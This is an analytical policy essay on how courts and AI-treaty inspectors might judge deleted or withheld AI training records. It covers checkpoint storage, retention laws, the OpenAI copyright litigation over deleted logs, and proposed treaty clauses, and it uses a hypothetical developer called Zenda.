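The optimiser's figures take up most of a checkpoint. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 bytes per parameter, or weight. Two of those bytes hold the weight in the short form that chips use for most calculations, and the other 12 hold a more precise copy and two running averages. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio, with a checkpoint at least seven times the size of the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model at about 840 GB, or 12 bytes per parameter, because it leaves out the short copy.

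Developers save checkpoints often because large training runs break down often. Han and colleagues report that Meta's training of Llama 3 stopped 466 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and that 419 of these interruptions were unexpected failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a run on 504 chips in which the software saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours during the main phase. Developers typically save one every few hundred steps, according to *BitSnap* (2025), and sometimes at every step, according to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025).

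Software often overwrites a checkpoint once a newer one is safely stored, because the developer rarely needs the older one. Engineers call these rolling checkpoints. Han and colleagues designed a system that stores recent changes in the memory of the training machines and their neighbours, and less often sends a full copy to remote storage. Once the full copy arrives, the system deletes the older data in memory without an employee having to decide to delete it.

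Some developers also archive a few checkpoints. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model whose developers copied the newest checkpoint off a rented machine about every two hours. They archived one every 10,000 steps and at the end of each training stage.

When training ends, a developer can delete the optimiser state and keep only the weights, which saves six-sevenths of the storage space. Inspectors can still test what the model does, but they can no longer restart its training exactly. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes the optimiser state as essential for a restart, and *LLMTailor* warns that omitting it can make resumed training erratic. If inspectors restarted Zenda's training from the weights alone, their results might therefore differ from the training log even if the log were honest.

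Developers also have an ordinary reason to delete failed runs, because nobody plans to use a model whose training crashed or went badly. These runs can still matter to inspectors. A failed attempt to train a grid-attack model would not breach a treaty that forbids only models capable of such attacks, but it would be strong evidence of what Zenda was trying to do in its next run.

The transcripts of reinforcement learning could be even more revealing. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the software rewards the better attempts, so the transcripts show which tasks the developer set. A developer may have no further use for the transcripts after scoring them, but they are fairly cheap to keep. Suppose Zenda's model made a billion attempts of 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each. At about 4 bytes per token, the transcripts would fill 40 TB, less than three full checkpoints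 of a trillion-parameter model.

Engineers also produce debugging logs to trace faults, and these logs lose most of their value once the fault is fixed. Deleting them is usually harmless, though they may contain the only record of when a run stopped or what it was processing.

Developers can also lose a training log by accident. For about the first five days of the Tamil project, the copying program saved the checkpoints but not the measurements and logs, which existed only on a rented machine that was due to shut itself down after the run. The developers noticed the gap and copied the files by hand. Otherwise, they might have lost the log needed to interpret the checkpoints they had archived.

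### The cost of keeping checkpoints

A full checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters takes up 14 TB. Over 90 days, slightly longer than Zenda's eleven weeks, a developer could keep any of the following:

| What the developer keeps | Size of each | Number | Total | What inspectors could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full checkpoint every hour | 14 TB | 2,160 | About 30 PB (30,000 TB) | Restart training from any hour, or test the model as it was then |
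| A full checkpoint every week | 14 TB | 13 | 182 TB | Restart training from 13 points |
| The weights alone, every day | 2 TB | 90 | 180 TB | Test what the model could do on each day |
| A fingerprint of every hourly checkpoint | 32 bytes | 2,160 | About 70 KB | Check whether a checkpoint that turns up later is genuine |

Keeping every hourly checkpoint would take about 13 times the capacity of the storage system used in the 504-chip run, although a developer with a trillion-parameter model would probably have a larger system. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, the hourly checkpoints would cost about $600,000 a month and the daily weights $3,600. A rich developer could afford the larger bill, but the files would be nearly identical and have no business use, so deleting most full checkpoints is ordinary. If Zenda kept neither weekly checkpoints nor daily weights, it would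 need a better explanation than the price of storage.

The weekly checkpoints cost about as much as the daily weights and are better for testing whether the training log is true. But the daily weights are better for finding out whether the model ever had the prohibited capability, because Zenda could have trained the model to have it and then trained it away between two weekly copies.

Compression could reduce these totals. *BitSnap* reports shrinking the weights by a factor of 16 and the optimiser's figures by a factor of 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes saving only what has changed, which takes 5 to 20 GB instead of 840 GB. But these smaller files are useless without the full checkpoint they start from, so Zenda could not delete the full checkpoints and claim to have replaced them.

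A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that software calculates from a file. Changing the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it, so keeping one reveals no secrets. The Tamil project's software checked the fingerprints of its data files every hour or two to make sure the files hadn't changed.

If a copy of a deleted checkpoint turns up, perhaps on a contractor's machine, inspectors can use the checkpoint's fingerprint to confirm that the copy came from the declared run. The fingerprint alone does not show what the model could do. A list of fingerprints kept only on Zenda's own machines would prove less, because Zenda could have written it afterwards. A later section therefore discusses storing fingerprints with third parties.

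A mismatched fingerprint does not prove tampering either. The developers of the Tamil model converted some checkpoints to another file format for testing. For one checkpoint, the converted model's scores for possible next tokens differed from the original's by no more than 0.0051, and the highest-scoring token was always the same, but the converted file's fingerprint would have been completely different. Inspectors should ask about conversions before they accuse anyone of substituting a file.

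A developer cannot use cost as an excuse for keeping no fingerprints, but their absence is not necessarily evidence of guilt. If most innocent developers don't keep them, Zenda might well have kept none even if it were innocent. Their absence would be more suspicious if Zenda had fingerprinted the checkpoints of all its other models.

### What the law makes developers keep

The EU's AI Act has retention rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. When those rules apply, suppliers will have to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale or into use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. They will also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 12* defines these logs as automatic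 records of events over a system's lifetime, which would cover a deployed system's activity but presumably not the training of the model inside it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers records more like those in the Zenda dispute, but it binds only developers that sign it. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI rules, requires them to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. They must keep the documentation as evidence of compliance and protect it from unintended changes.

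The European Commission says the safety chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires them to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, safety tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model reaches the market, and documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. The incident documentation includes an analysis of the inputs and outputs that contributed to the incident, so a developer that deleted its output log straight after an incident would struggle to comply.

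These duties mostly cover descriptions of a model, not the model itself. A signatory could describe its safety tests in detail and still delete the checkpoint it tested. The code requires tests to be reproducible, which is a good reason to keep that checkpoint, but it does not clearly require developers to do so. The ten-year periods also start when a model reaches the market, so they might never start for a model that Zenda trained for its own use or for the defence ministry.

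American state laws require less. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the state's law on advanced AI models, contains one retention duty. If a developer redacts part of a document the law requires it to publish, it must keep the redacted text for five years.

New York nearly adopted a stricter record-keeping rule than California's. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the first version of the state's RAISE Act, which required developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as a model was in use and five years afterwards. The governor signed a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business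 law* (2026) drops that duty and has the same five-year rule as California.

| Rule | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation of high-risk systems | 10 years |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least 6 months |
| EU code, transparency | Earlier versions of model documentation | Until 10 years after the model reaches the market |
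| EU code, safety | Descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards | At least 10 years after it reaches the market |
| EU code, safety | Documentation of serious incidents | At least 5 years |
| California and New York | Text blacked out of published documents | 5 years |

None of these rules clearly requires a developer to keep a checkpoint or a complete training log. The two American laws do not list failing to keep records among the violations that carry their main fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that California's fines are up to $1 million per violation, and New York's are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

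Both states can still penalize deletion indirectly, because they can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. If Zenda's framework promised to archive a checkpoint every week, deleting them all would be a violation even though neither law mentions checkpoints. But a cautious developer can avoid the risk by making no such promise.

### Privacy rules that require deletion

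Some laws require companies to delete data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids them to keep personal data for longer than they need it, and lets people demand its erasure in some cases. It makes an exception for data needed in legal claims. Data protection law can also override the six-month minimum for keeping logs in Article 19 of the AI Act.

These rules can explain the loss of output logs, which may contain users' medical questions or private letters, and of reinforcement learning transcripts that include real conversations. They are a poor excuse for deleting chip activity logs or fingerprints, which normally contain nothing about users.

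A court may require a developer to keep data it promised to delete, even personal data. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs for a copyright case covered in the next section. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the order included chats users had asked OpenAI to delete and data covered by legal rights of erasure. In October the court approved an agreement that ended the duty to keep new logs and excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

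Maatman and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, conclude that separating disputed data is better than destroying it. Zenda could move an output log to where its products can't access it and lock it until a tribunal decided who could search it. If Zenda deleted the log after receiving the inspectors' letter and cited privacy, the tribunal should ask why it hadn't separated the log instead, or at least asked for instructions.

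### Signs of a suspicious loss

The best evidence of a routine loss is a retention schedule that Zenda fixed before anyone questioned its training run. If software carried out the schedule, its settings history should show when somebody last changed it. A company can still use an old schedule to disguise the destruction of evidence, as the trial judge found in the British American Tobacco case. The tribunal should therefore also check whether the schedule makes engineering sense. A developer can reasonably delete hourly checkpoints after a week. But it would normally keep test results about electricity grids to compare with later results, and the files are small, so deleting them on the day they appear does not make sense.

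Timing matters too, but overwriting soon after notice is not suspicious in itself. If Zenda's software replaces a checkpoint every hour, it will overwrite one within an hour of the inspectors' letter unless somebody stops it. The tribunal needs to know how quickly Zenda could have stopped the overwriting and when it did. A letter might take a day to reach the right engineer, but it shouldn't take three weeks. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product, and a developer with such controls has less excuse for delay.

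A retention schedule usually deletes files by age or type. Suppose Zenda's checkpoints from weeks five to seven are missing, but those from weeks one to four and eight to eleven survive. A simple age rule wouldn't produce that gap. If the training log shows that Zenda used data about substations in the missing weeks, the gap is much more suspicious than the loss of all eleven weeks would be.

The tribunal should also compare this training run with Zenda's other runs. A sudden change in practice can be revealing, as it was at Arthur Andersen. If Zenda archived weekly checkpoints of its last six models but none of this one, it should have to explain the change. A new engineer or a much larger model might be a good reason.

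Zenda's storage records can be used to check the explanation that it needed the space. Russian experts also blamed a lack of space for the Moscow anti-doping laboratory's deletions, although the laboratory's disk was nearly empty. In the 504-chip run, the storage system's contents grew from about 450 TB to 963 TB in 55 days but still filled less than half its capacity. A developer with that much free space could not easily blame a shortage, unless it expected to need the rest soon.

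Copies often survive elsewhere. A developer that tests checkpoints during training, as the makers of the Tamil model did, may leave copies on the machines that ran the tests. In a system like the one Han and colleagues designed, the software clears memory only after the remote copy is safe, so clearing memory cannot explain a missing remote copy. If every copy disappears on the same day from machines with different deletion schedules, somebody probably deleted them on purpose. If Zenda finds and hands over a surviving copy, that repairs some of the damage and makes it more likely that the loss was innocent.

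Prompt disclosure also suggests that a loss was routine, but less strongly. An innocent developer has good reason to report a loss before inspectors discover it and to supply the deletion records with the report, but a guilty developer with good legal advice might do the same. A false explanation is stronger evidence of guilt than prompt disclosure is of innocence, because an innocent developer rarely needs to give one.

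The tribunal cannot simply count these signs, because a single act can produce more than one. If one engineer deleted only the checkpoints from the substation weeks, the loss would be selective and would also depart from Zenda's usual practice, but the tribunal should count those two signs as one.

### Two deletions compared

Suppose again that the probability of a breach starts at 20%. The other figures here are also invented.

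In one case, Zenda's schedule, fixed before the run, overwrote every checkpoint and archived none. Suppose that 90% of guilty developers and 60% of innocent ones use such a schedule, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The 60% excludes innocent developers who overwrite checkpoints but archive a few. Out of 100 developers, 18 of the 20 guilty ones and 48 of the 80 innocent ones would have lost their checkpoints this way, so the probability of a breach rises only from 20% to 27%.

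In the other case, Zenda still had its checkpoints when the inspectors wrote, and an employee who knew about the letter deleted them. Suppose that 40% of guilty developers would do this and 2% of innocent ones, perhaps to hide something embarrassing but lawful. Guilty developers are then 20 times as likely to do it, a ratio of 20. Out of 1,000 developers, 80 guilty and 16 innocent ones would delete their checkpoints, so the probability of a breach rises to 83%.

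Whether a loss is routine or suspicious depends on when and how the files disappeared, so small records that show this can matter more than a large volume of model weights. Zenda's storage system may have logged the time of each deletion and the account responsible. If those entries are missing too, the tribunal should find out whether the system normally keeps them. It should also compare any surviving entries with records from other machines, because a person who can delete a file can sometimes change the date as well, as somebody did at the Moscow laboratory.

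A guilty developer that plans ahead will prefer to overwrite records on a schedule, because with these figures the tribunal would put its probability of guilt at 27% instead of 83%. The tribunal can't solve this by treating scheduled overwriting as suspicious, because 48 of the 66 developers with such a schedule would be innocent. Only a duty to keep certain checkpoints, in force before the training run begins, would remove this option.

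## What has happened when AI companies deleted or withheld records?

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build ChatGPT. Other publishers, including the New York Daily News and Ziff Davis, and several groups of authors also sued. The federal court in New York now handles the cases together. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang manages the exchange of evidence, and District Judge Sidney Stein reviews her orders.

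The publishers want to know which articles OpenAI trained its models on, which the training datasets would show. They also want to know how often ChatGPT repeats their articles to users (lawyers in the case call this regurgitation) or fetches them from the web to answer a question, which the output logs would show. OpenAI holds both sets of records, and the two sides have argued for more than two years about what it deleted and what it could have searched. Most of their claims are still allegations.

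### The erased search results

OpenAI let the publishers search its training data on machines it controlled, in a single room in San Francisco. In November 2024 the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all of the publishers' programs and search results on one of those machines.

OpenAI gives a different account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, and the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times was wrongly using for storage. OpenAI says no data was lost and the Times only had to run its searches again.

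Neither account justifies an adverse inference. The erased files were the publishers' own work, and the datasets they had searched still existed. The erasure lost them time, so the natural remedy would be for whoever caused it to pay for the repeat searches.

### The order to keep every chat

OpenAI keeps output logs in searchable tables for about 30 days. It then deletes some, including chats users have deleted, and compresses the rest for long-term storage. In January 2024, The Times asked OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output. A year later, the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to keep at least the logs containing their articles, and OpenAI replied that it had no technology for identifying those logs.

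On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Three days later she declined to reconsider, in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). The order covered all users' chats because OpenAI had said it could not separate the relevant ones. An agreement in October, described in the previous section, ended the duty to keep new logs.

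The order did not find that OpenAI had destroyed evidence, but it made later deletions easier to challenge. If OpenAI deleted a chat in June 2025, the publishers could cite the order, whereas for a chat deleted in April they had to argue that OpenAI should already have suspended its normal deletion practice.

### Twenty million logs, then 88 million

The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million logs but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed course in October 2025 and proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' works.

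Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with names and other identifying details removed. In a memorandum to Stein, OpenAI (2025) objected that she had given too little weight to users' privacy and that the disclosure was disproportionate to the needs of the case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. Lee explains that even chats without copied articles were relevant, because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers. The judges accepted that users had real privacy interests but thought the small sample, the removal of identifying details and limits on who could see the logs protected those interests well enough.

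Wang also considered why OpenAI had prepared all 20 million logs and then refused to hand them over. She wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind or never intended to produce them, and that neither possibility "bode[d] well for OpenAI". Her inference concerned OpenAI's conduct in the case, not the contents of the logs.

OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per log. At a hearing in January, Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

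In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to block the regurgitation of books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those logs are better evidence than later ones of what the model would repeat without the filter, but worse evidence of what users actually received.

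OpenAI had argued that these older logs were unrepresentative and useless to the case. In May it told the publishers that the larger of the two datasets, with 78 million chats, had been available on an inspection machine since April 2025. If so, OpenAI had spent months opposing the release of chats it had already made available, and had not entirely hidden the data.

### What the publishers say OpenAI deleted

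The publishers asked for sanctions on 9 July 2026. In their motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) make these allegations about the logs:

| Records | What the publishers allege | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chats | OpenAI compressed tens of billions, on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued | The chats, in storage that is hard to search |
| Chats that users deleted or chose not to save | OpenAI destroyed billions | Nothing that OpenAI can restore, by its own account |
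| Logs from the API, through which other companies' software uses the models | OpenAI destroyed virtually all of them | Very little |
| Logs chosen for the 20 million sample | OpenAI let over a million disappear after the May 2025 order | Substitutes that OpenAI supplied |

OpenAI disclosed what share of all chats it had deleted between ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and March 2025, and gave further figures for April to July 2025. These rates are redacted in the public copy of the motion, so outsiders cannot tell whether the share was small or large.

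Unlike the deleted logs, the compressed logs still exist, since OpenAI drew its sample of 20 million logs from compressed storage. The dispute over them is about the cost of retrieving and searching them, which a court can settle by ordering a larger sample or splitting the cost between the parties.

The API logs could be more damaging. The publishers say that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched these logs for the examples of regurgitation attached to the complaint. If OpenAI then deleted nearly all of the logs, it knew they mattered. But the motion gives no dates for the deletions, and some logs may already have been gone.

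The publishers also say in the motion that OpenAI replaced 10% of the sample, 5% because it had deleted the original logs and another 5% because of a processing error. The second group was 731,402 logs, which is 3.7% of the 20 million in the sample, so the total is about 9%.

Losing 9% of the logs would hardly change the estimate if the missing logs were like the rest, but it could matter if they were unusual. If they contained copied articles ten times as often as the others, for example, they would have held almost as many examples as the remaining 91% of the sample. A user who asks ChatGPT for a paywalled article may be more likely to delete the chat afterwards, but people also delete chats about their health or their employers.

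Wang ordered OpenAI to search logs from its 30-day tables for the publishers' content, to help assess the deletions. The results are also blacked out in the public motion. A search like this would show whether deletion removed an unusual amount of copying if it covered both the chats that users deleted and those they kept.

### What OpenAI said it could search

Most seriously, the publishers allege that OpenAI misled the court about its tools for searching its data. In September 2024 the company said it had no efficient way to search its training datasets. In May 2025 one of its engineers, Vinnie Monaco, declared under oath that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large dataset of output logs for specific content, and that building one would be very costly.

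Monaco later testified on OpenAI's behalf about Project Giraffe, the company's internal work on regurgitation. In *Opinion & Order Re: Monaco Deposition* (Wang, 2026), the judge found that he "was not sufficiently prepared" and ordered him to testify again. According to the publishers, he admitted on 8 April 2026 that OpenAI could search output logs and that by June 2023 it had collected 78 million chats, with personal details removed. The most important parts of his testimony are blacked out.

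The publishers had asked OpenAI to search each month's logs for their articles before deleting anything. OpenAI replied that this was technically impossible, so the court had to choose between keeping everyone's chats and letting the deletions continue. If the publishers are right that this reply was false, OpenAI's innocent explanation for many of the deletions becomes much weaker, and the reply would also be evidence that OpenAI meant to keep the logs out of the case.

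But OpenAI's ability to search 78 million prepared chats does not prove that it could search tens of billions of compressed ones. OpenAI told the court that it couldn't search all its outputs for any training data, and that Project Giraffe addressed a different but closely related question. This argument works less well for Monaco's declaration, because 78 million chats is a large dataset by most standards. Whether his statement was false depends on what the Giraffe tools could do, which the public filings don't show.

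### The findings the publishers want

The publishers ask the court to do five things:

1. Bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs for any purpose.
2. Find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" use and regurgitation of the publishers' articles.
3. Bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise.
4. Tell the jury that these findings bind it.
5. Make OpenAI pay the legal and expert fees that its conduct caused.

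The second, third and fourth requests go well beyond an adverse inference, because they would bar OpenAI from contesting the finding even if the surviving logs contradicted it.

The publishers rely mainly on a federal rule about disobeying court orders, and they say even negligence can justify sanctions under it. Rule 37(e) would require proof of intent before the court could make a finding about what the lost logs contained, and the publishers say they have that proof too. If the court applied the first rule instead, it might treat systematic copying as an established fact merely because OpenAI had been careless. The 2015 amendment to Rule 37(e) was meant to prevent that kind of result.

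The first request seems better matched to the harm. The publishers want to stop OpenAI from using the sample but still use it themselves for limited purposes, such as showing how ChatGPT uses their articles. A skewed sample can prove that something happened without proving that it was rare, which is a reason for treating the two sides differently. Similarly, if Zenda had kept only some of its checkpoints, one that could attack a power grid would be strong evidence against Ruritania, but several harmless ones would not clear it.

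### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI opposed the publishers' sanctions motion on 14 August 2026. Law360's Moreno (2026) reports that OpenAI denied violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search for copyrighted material. OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It also said that it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the disputed conduct as routine in a heavily litigated case.

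OpenAI's main public argument is about privacy. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026) reports that when the publishers filed their motion, an OpenAI spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the publishers of invading the privacy of people uninvolved in the case. OpenAI says the New York Times at first demanded 1.4 billion private chats and wanted the company to keep even chats that users had chosen to delete.

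Privacy is a good explanation for the deletions before May 2025. OpenAI would probably have deleted those chats whether or not they contained news articles, because its users asked it to. Privacy is a weaker explanation for deletions after the order, because the order let OpenAI protect users by storing their chats separately. OpenAI asked the judges to change the order, but it had to obey in the meantime. Wang said in February 2026 that "how and whether" OpenAI had obeyed was still an issue.

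OpenAI also objected that the judge and the Times had relied on its rival Anthropic's willingness to hand over five million chats in another lawsuit. Anthropic's cooperation suggests that producing chats is possible, but one company's choice is a poor basis for estimating how often innocent developers would refuse, especially when OpenAI had to produce four times as many chats.

OpenAI and the Times accuse each other of destroying evidence. OpenAI says that the Times secretly deleted records of its staff's use of OpenAI's models, and that nobody disputed this in court. The Times did dispute that description, according to MLex's *OpenAI 'dramatized' allegations of deleted chat logs, New York Times says* (2025), saying that it had inadvertently deleted a limited set of logs and preserved the "vast majority" of the relevant ones. Although OpenAI's deletions were far larger, the court should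 ask both parties what they knew, when they knew it and what they could have kept.

No ruling on the July motion appears to have become public by November 2026. On 2 November, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the court had not yet decided whether OpenAI's copying was fair use. OpenAI's list of the year's court orders includes none on sanctions.

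### The deleted book datasets

The authors' dispute with OpenAI is about two training datasets, Books1 and Books2, which OpenAI had downloaded from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate site. In a court filing, *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), the authors say OpenAI deleted both datasets in the summer of 2022 after consulting its in-house lawyers and outside litigation counsel. They add that, by OpenAI's own account, it has never deleted any other training dataset.

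OpenAI called the authors' account misleading. In its reply to the judge, OpenAI (2025) said that it removed the datasets in July 2022, that GPT-3.5 was the last model trained on such data, and that no model then available had been trained on LibGen books. The authors' lawsuits began in 2023, so whether OpenAI had a duty to keep the datasets depends on whether it could foresee those lawsuits. The presence of litigation lawyers suggests that it was thinking about legal trouble, although a company might also ask lawyers how to get rid of pirated books.

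OpenAI first said that it deleted the datasets because of "non-use", then claimed that its reasons were confidential communications with lawyers. Wang wrote that its position on this had "shifted several times", according to a report on ArcaMax. She read some of the communications herself, which the International Court of Justice never did with Serbia's minutes. She then ordered OpenAI to give those communications to the authors, along with its other written exchanges with in-house lawyers about the deletion (Hershberger, 2025, *OpenAI Must Share Communications, Testify on Pirated Datasets*).

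The communications may matter more than the datasets. OpenAI admits where the books came from, so the authors don't need an adverse inference to prove that, but it is still unclear whether the company knew it was breaking the law. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* quotes Yvette Joy Liebesman, a law professor, who thought the messages could strengthen the authors' bargaining position if they revealed wilful infringement or spoliation, but said it wasn't known whether they did.

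An AI inspectorate could also easily misread a deletion like this one. If inspectors had learned in 2022 that a leading developer had consulted lawyers and then destroyed two training datasets, they might have suspected that the data taught a model something dangerous. Copyright is a much more likely reason to delete a library of pirated books.

### DeepSeek and Grok

Regulators have acted when companies gave poor answers or records may have been lost, without deciding what the missing information would have shown. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it kept that data. The authority found the reply inadequate and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The order protected those users while the questions remained open, and the authority did not first have to infer that DeepSeek was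 misusing their data.

In January 2026 the European Commission ordered the social media company X to keep its internal documents about Grok, the chatbot on its platform, until the end of the year. The order did not accuse X of destroying anything. Like Wang's order to OpenAI, it meant the company could not later blame routine deletion for missing records. But it covered internal company documents, which raise fewer privacy problems than millions of users' chats.

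### From copyright to a treaty

The publishers' case is of little help to a tribunal deciding whether Zenda trained a prohibited model. A large sample of chats can show how often ChatGPT repeats articles, but Zenda's output logs might contain no grid attacks, even if its model could produce them, because no user had asked for one.

A treaty tribunal would also find it harder to uncover the facts. The publishers say their request for sanctions followed at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences. Wang could call back an unprepared witness and read a company's legal advice, but the publishers still learned important details about OpenAI's search tools only after the deadline for gathering evidence. If Ruritania refused to let Zenda's engineers testify, a tribunal might never learn whether Zenda could have saved its checkpoints. It would then have to judge the excuse from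 the timing of the deletions and any other surviving records.

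## How can an AI agreement make refusals and losses easier to judge?

After publishers sued OpenAI, a judge in New York had to decide which logs the company should keep and then find out what it could search. The parties to an AI treaty could settle such questions before anyone starts training. No such treaty exists, but researchers have published draft clauses and verification plans. These explain in detail how inspectors could check a state that lets them in, but contain less detail on what a refusal proves.

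### What existing proposals provide

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* online to accompany their 2025 book on superintelligent AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and create an inspectorate, the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA).

The draft handles some refusals by withholding permission. A government must give the agency's staff supervised access to the training data before a smaller training run (10^22 to 10^24 operations), and too little access "is grounds for denying the training run". If the agency cannot tell whether a data centre's chips are doing prohibited work, the chips "must be powered off". The agency does not have to decide in either case whether anyone has broken the treaty.

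If Anyone Builds It's *Article X* covers challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand entry to a suspected site. If a majority of the agency's council approves, the state must let them in "within 24 hours of the ISIA calling for a challenge inspection". The article doesn't specify what happens if the state refuses, or what anyone may infer from the refusal. By contrast, the draft treats a planned training run as approved if the agency neither answers the report of it within 30 days nor asks for more time.

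The draft contains two useful presumptions. Unauthorised training that exceeds the draft's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so an accuser must prove the training but not the motive. Broken or surplus chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the agency certifies their destruction. A state that secretly destroyed its chips, as Iraq did its weapons, would therefore gain nothing.

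Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It* would let a state sabotage or even attack another's AI hardware as a last resort, given "credible evidence" of prohibited work towards superintelligence. A treaty with such a clause should state whether a refusal counts as credible evidence, and should at least rule out an attack based on a refusal alone.

Other proposals leave similar gaps. Baker and colleagues write in a footnote that uncooperativeness "could be presumed to indicate a substantive violation," but they set no conditions for that presumption. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter a state from combining several ambiguous violations into a serious one. Harack and colleagues mostly plan for a state that takes part in verification but cheats when it can get away with it, and they leave enforcement to others.

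### Records to keep and losses to report

Under the draft treaty, a government must hand over a model's checkpoints "upon request", but the clause sets no period for keeping them. If Zenda had overwritten its checkpoints before the request arrived, Ruritania could argue that it had nothing to hand over. A treaty can close this gap with a list of records and periods, such as this one:

| Record | How long to keep it | What inspectors need it for |
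|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of all checkpoints | Ten years | Detecting substituted files |
| A full checkpoint every week and the weights alone every day | Until inspectors release them | Testing earlier versions and restarting training |
| Training code, settings and data | Until inspectors release them | Re-running parts of the training |
| Chip activity logs | Until inspectors have accounted for the chips' time | Finding unexplained work |
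| Users' requests and the model's answers | A few days, with a random sample kept longer | Finding misuse without storing everyone's conversations |
| Records of deletions | Ten years | Checking explanations for losses |

The training records have no fixed expiry date because a state could otherwise delay an inspection until they expired. Baker and colleagues suggest storing users' data for perhaps days, especially if inspectors find no discrepancies. They also suggest that inspectors choose a sample from a list of the data's fingerprints, without seeing the data. If a fixed rule chose the fingerprints instead, a developer might be able to make small changes to an incriminating item until the rule no longer picked its fingerprint.

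Scher and Thiergart describe a method that could help measure how much a missing record matters. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, and inspectors check it, partly by re-running some of the work. The operator then tries to show that there are "not enough unverified chip hours remaining to carry out a violation".

For example, suppose Zenda ran 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for eleven weeks. At the efficiency that If Anyone Builds It assumes, the chips could perform about 6.6 × 10^25 operations. If training the prohibited model took at least 10^24 operations, Zenda would have to account for about 98.5% of the chips' time to rule it out. If every other record was complete, a lost log covering 1% of that time could not hide the prohibited run, but one covering 10% could hide six such runs.

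The treaty should also require a developer to report any loss promptly, perhaps within three days of discovering it. The report should list the missing files, when and how they disappeared, who or what deleted them, and where copies might survive. Early reporting makes the developer commit to an explanation before learning what other evidence inspectors have. The penalty for a loss should be lower if the developer reports it promptly, or developers will have a reason to hide accidents.

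### A precise request with a deadline

A request should name the training run, the records and the red line at issue, and describe the test, who would perform it and what the result would show. A state that received such a request could hardly claim to have misunderstood it. If the state objects, it should have to identify the part it objects to and propose an alternative.

Under the draft treaty, a state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution* justifies the shorter deadline on the grounds that digital developments can spread quickly.

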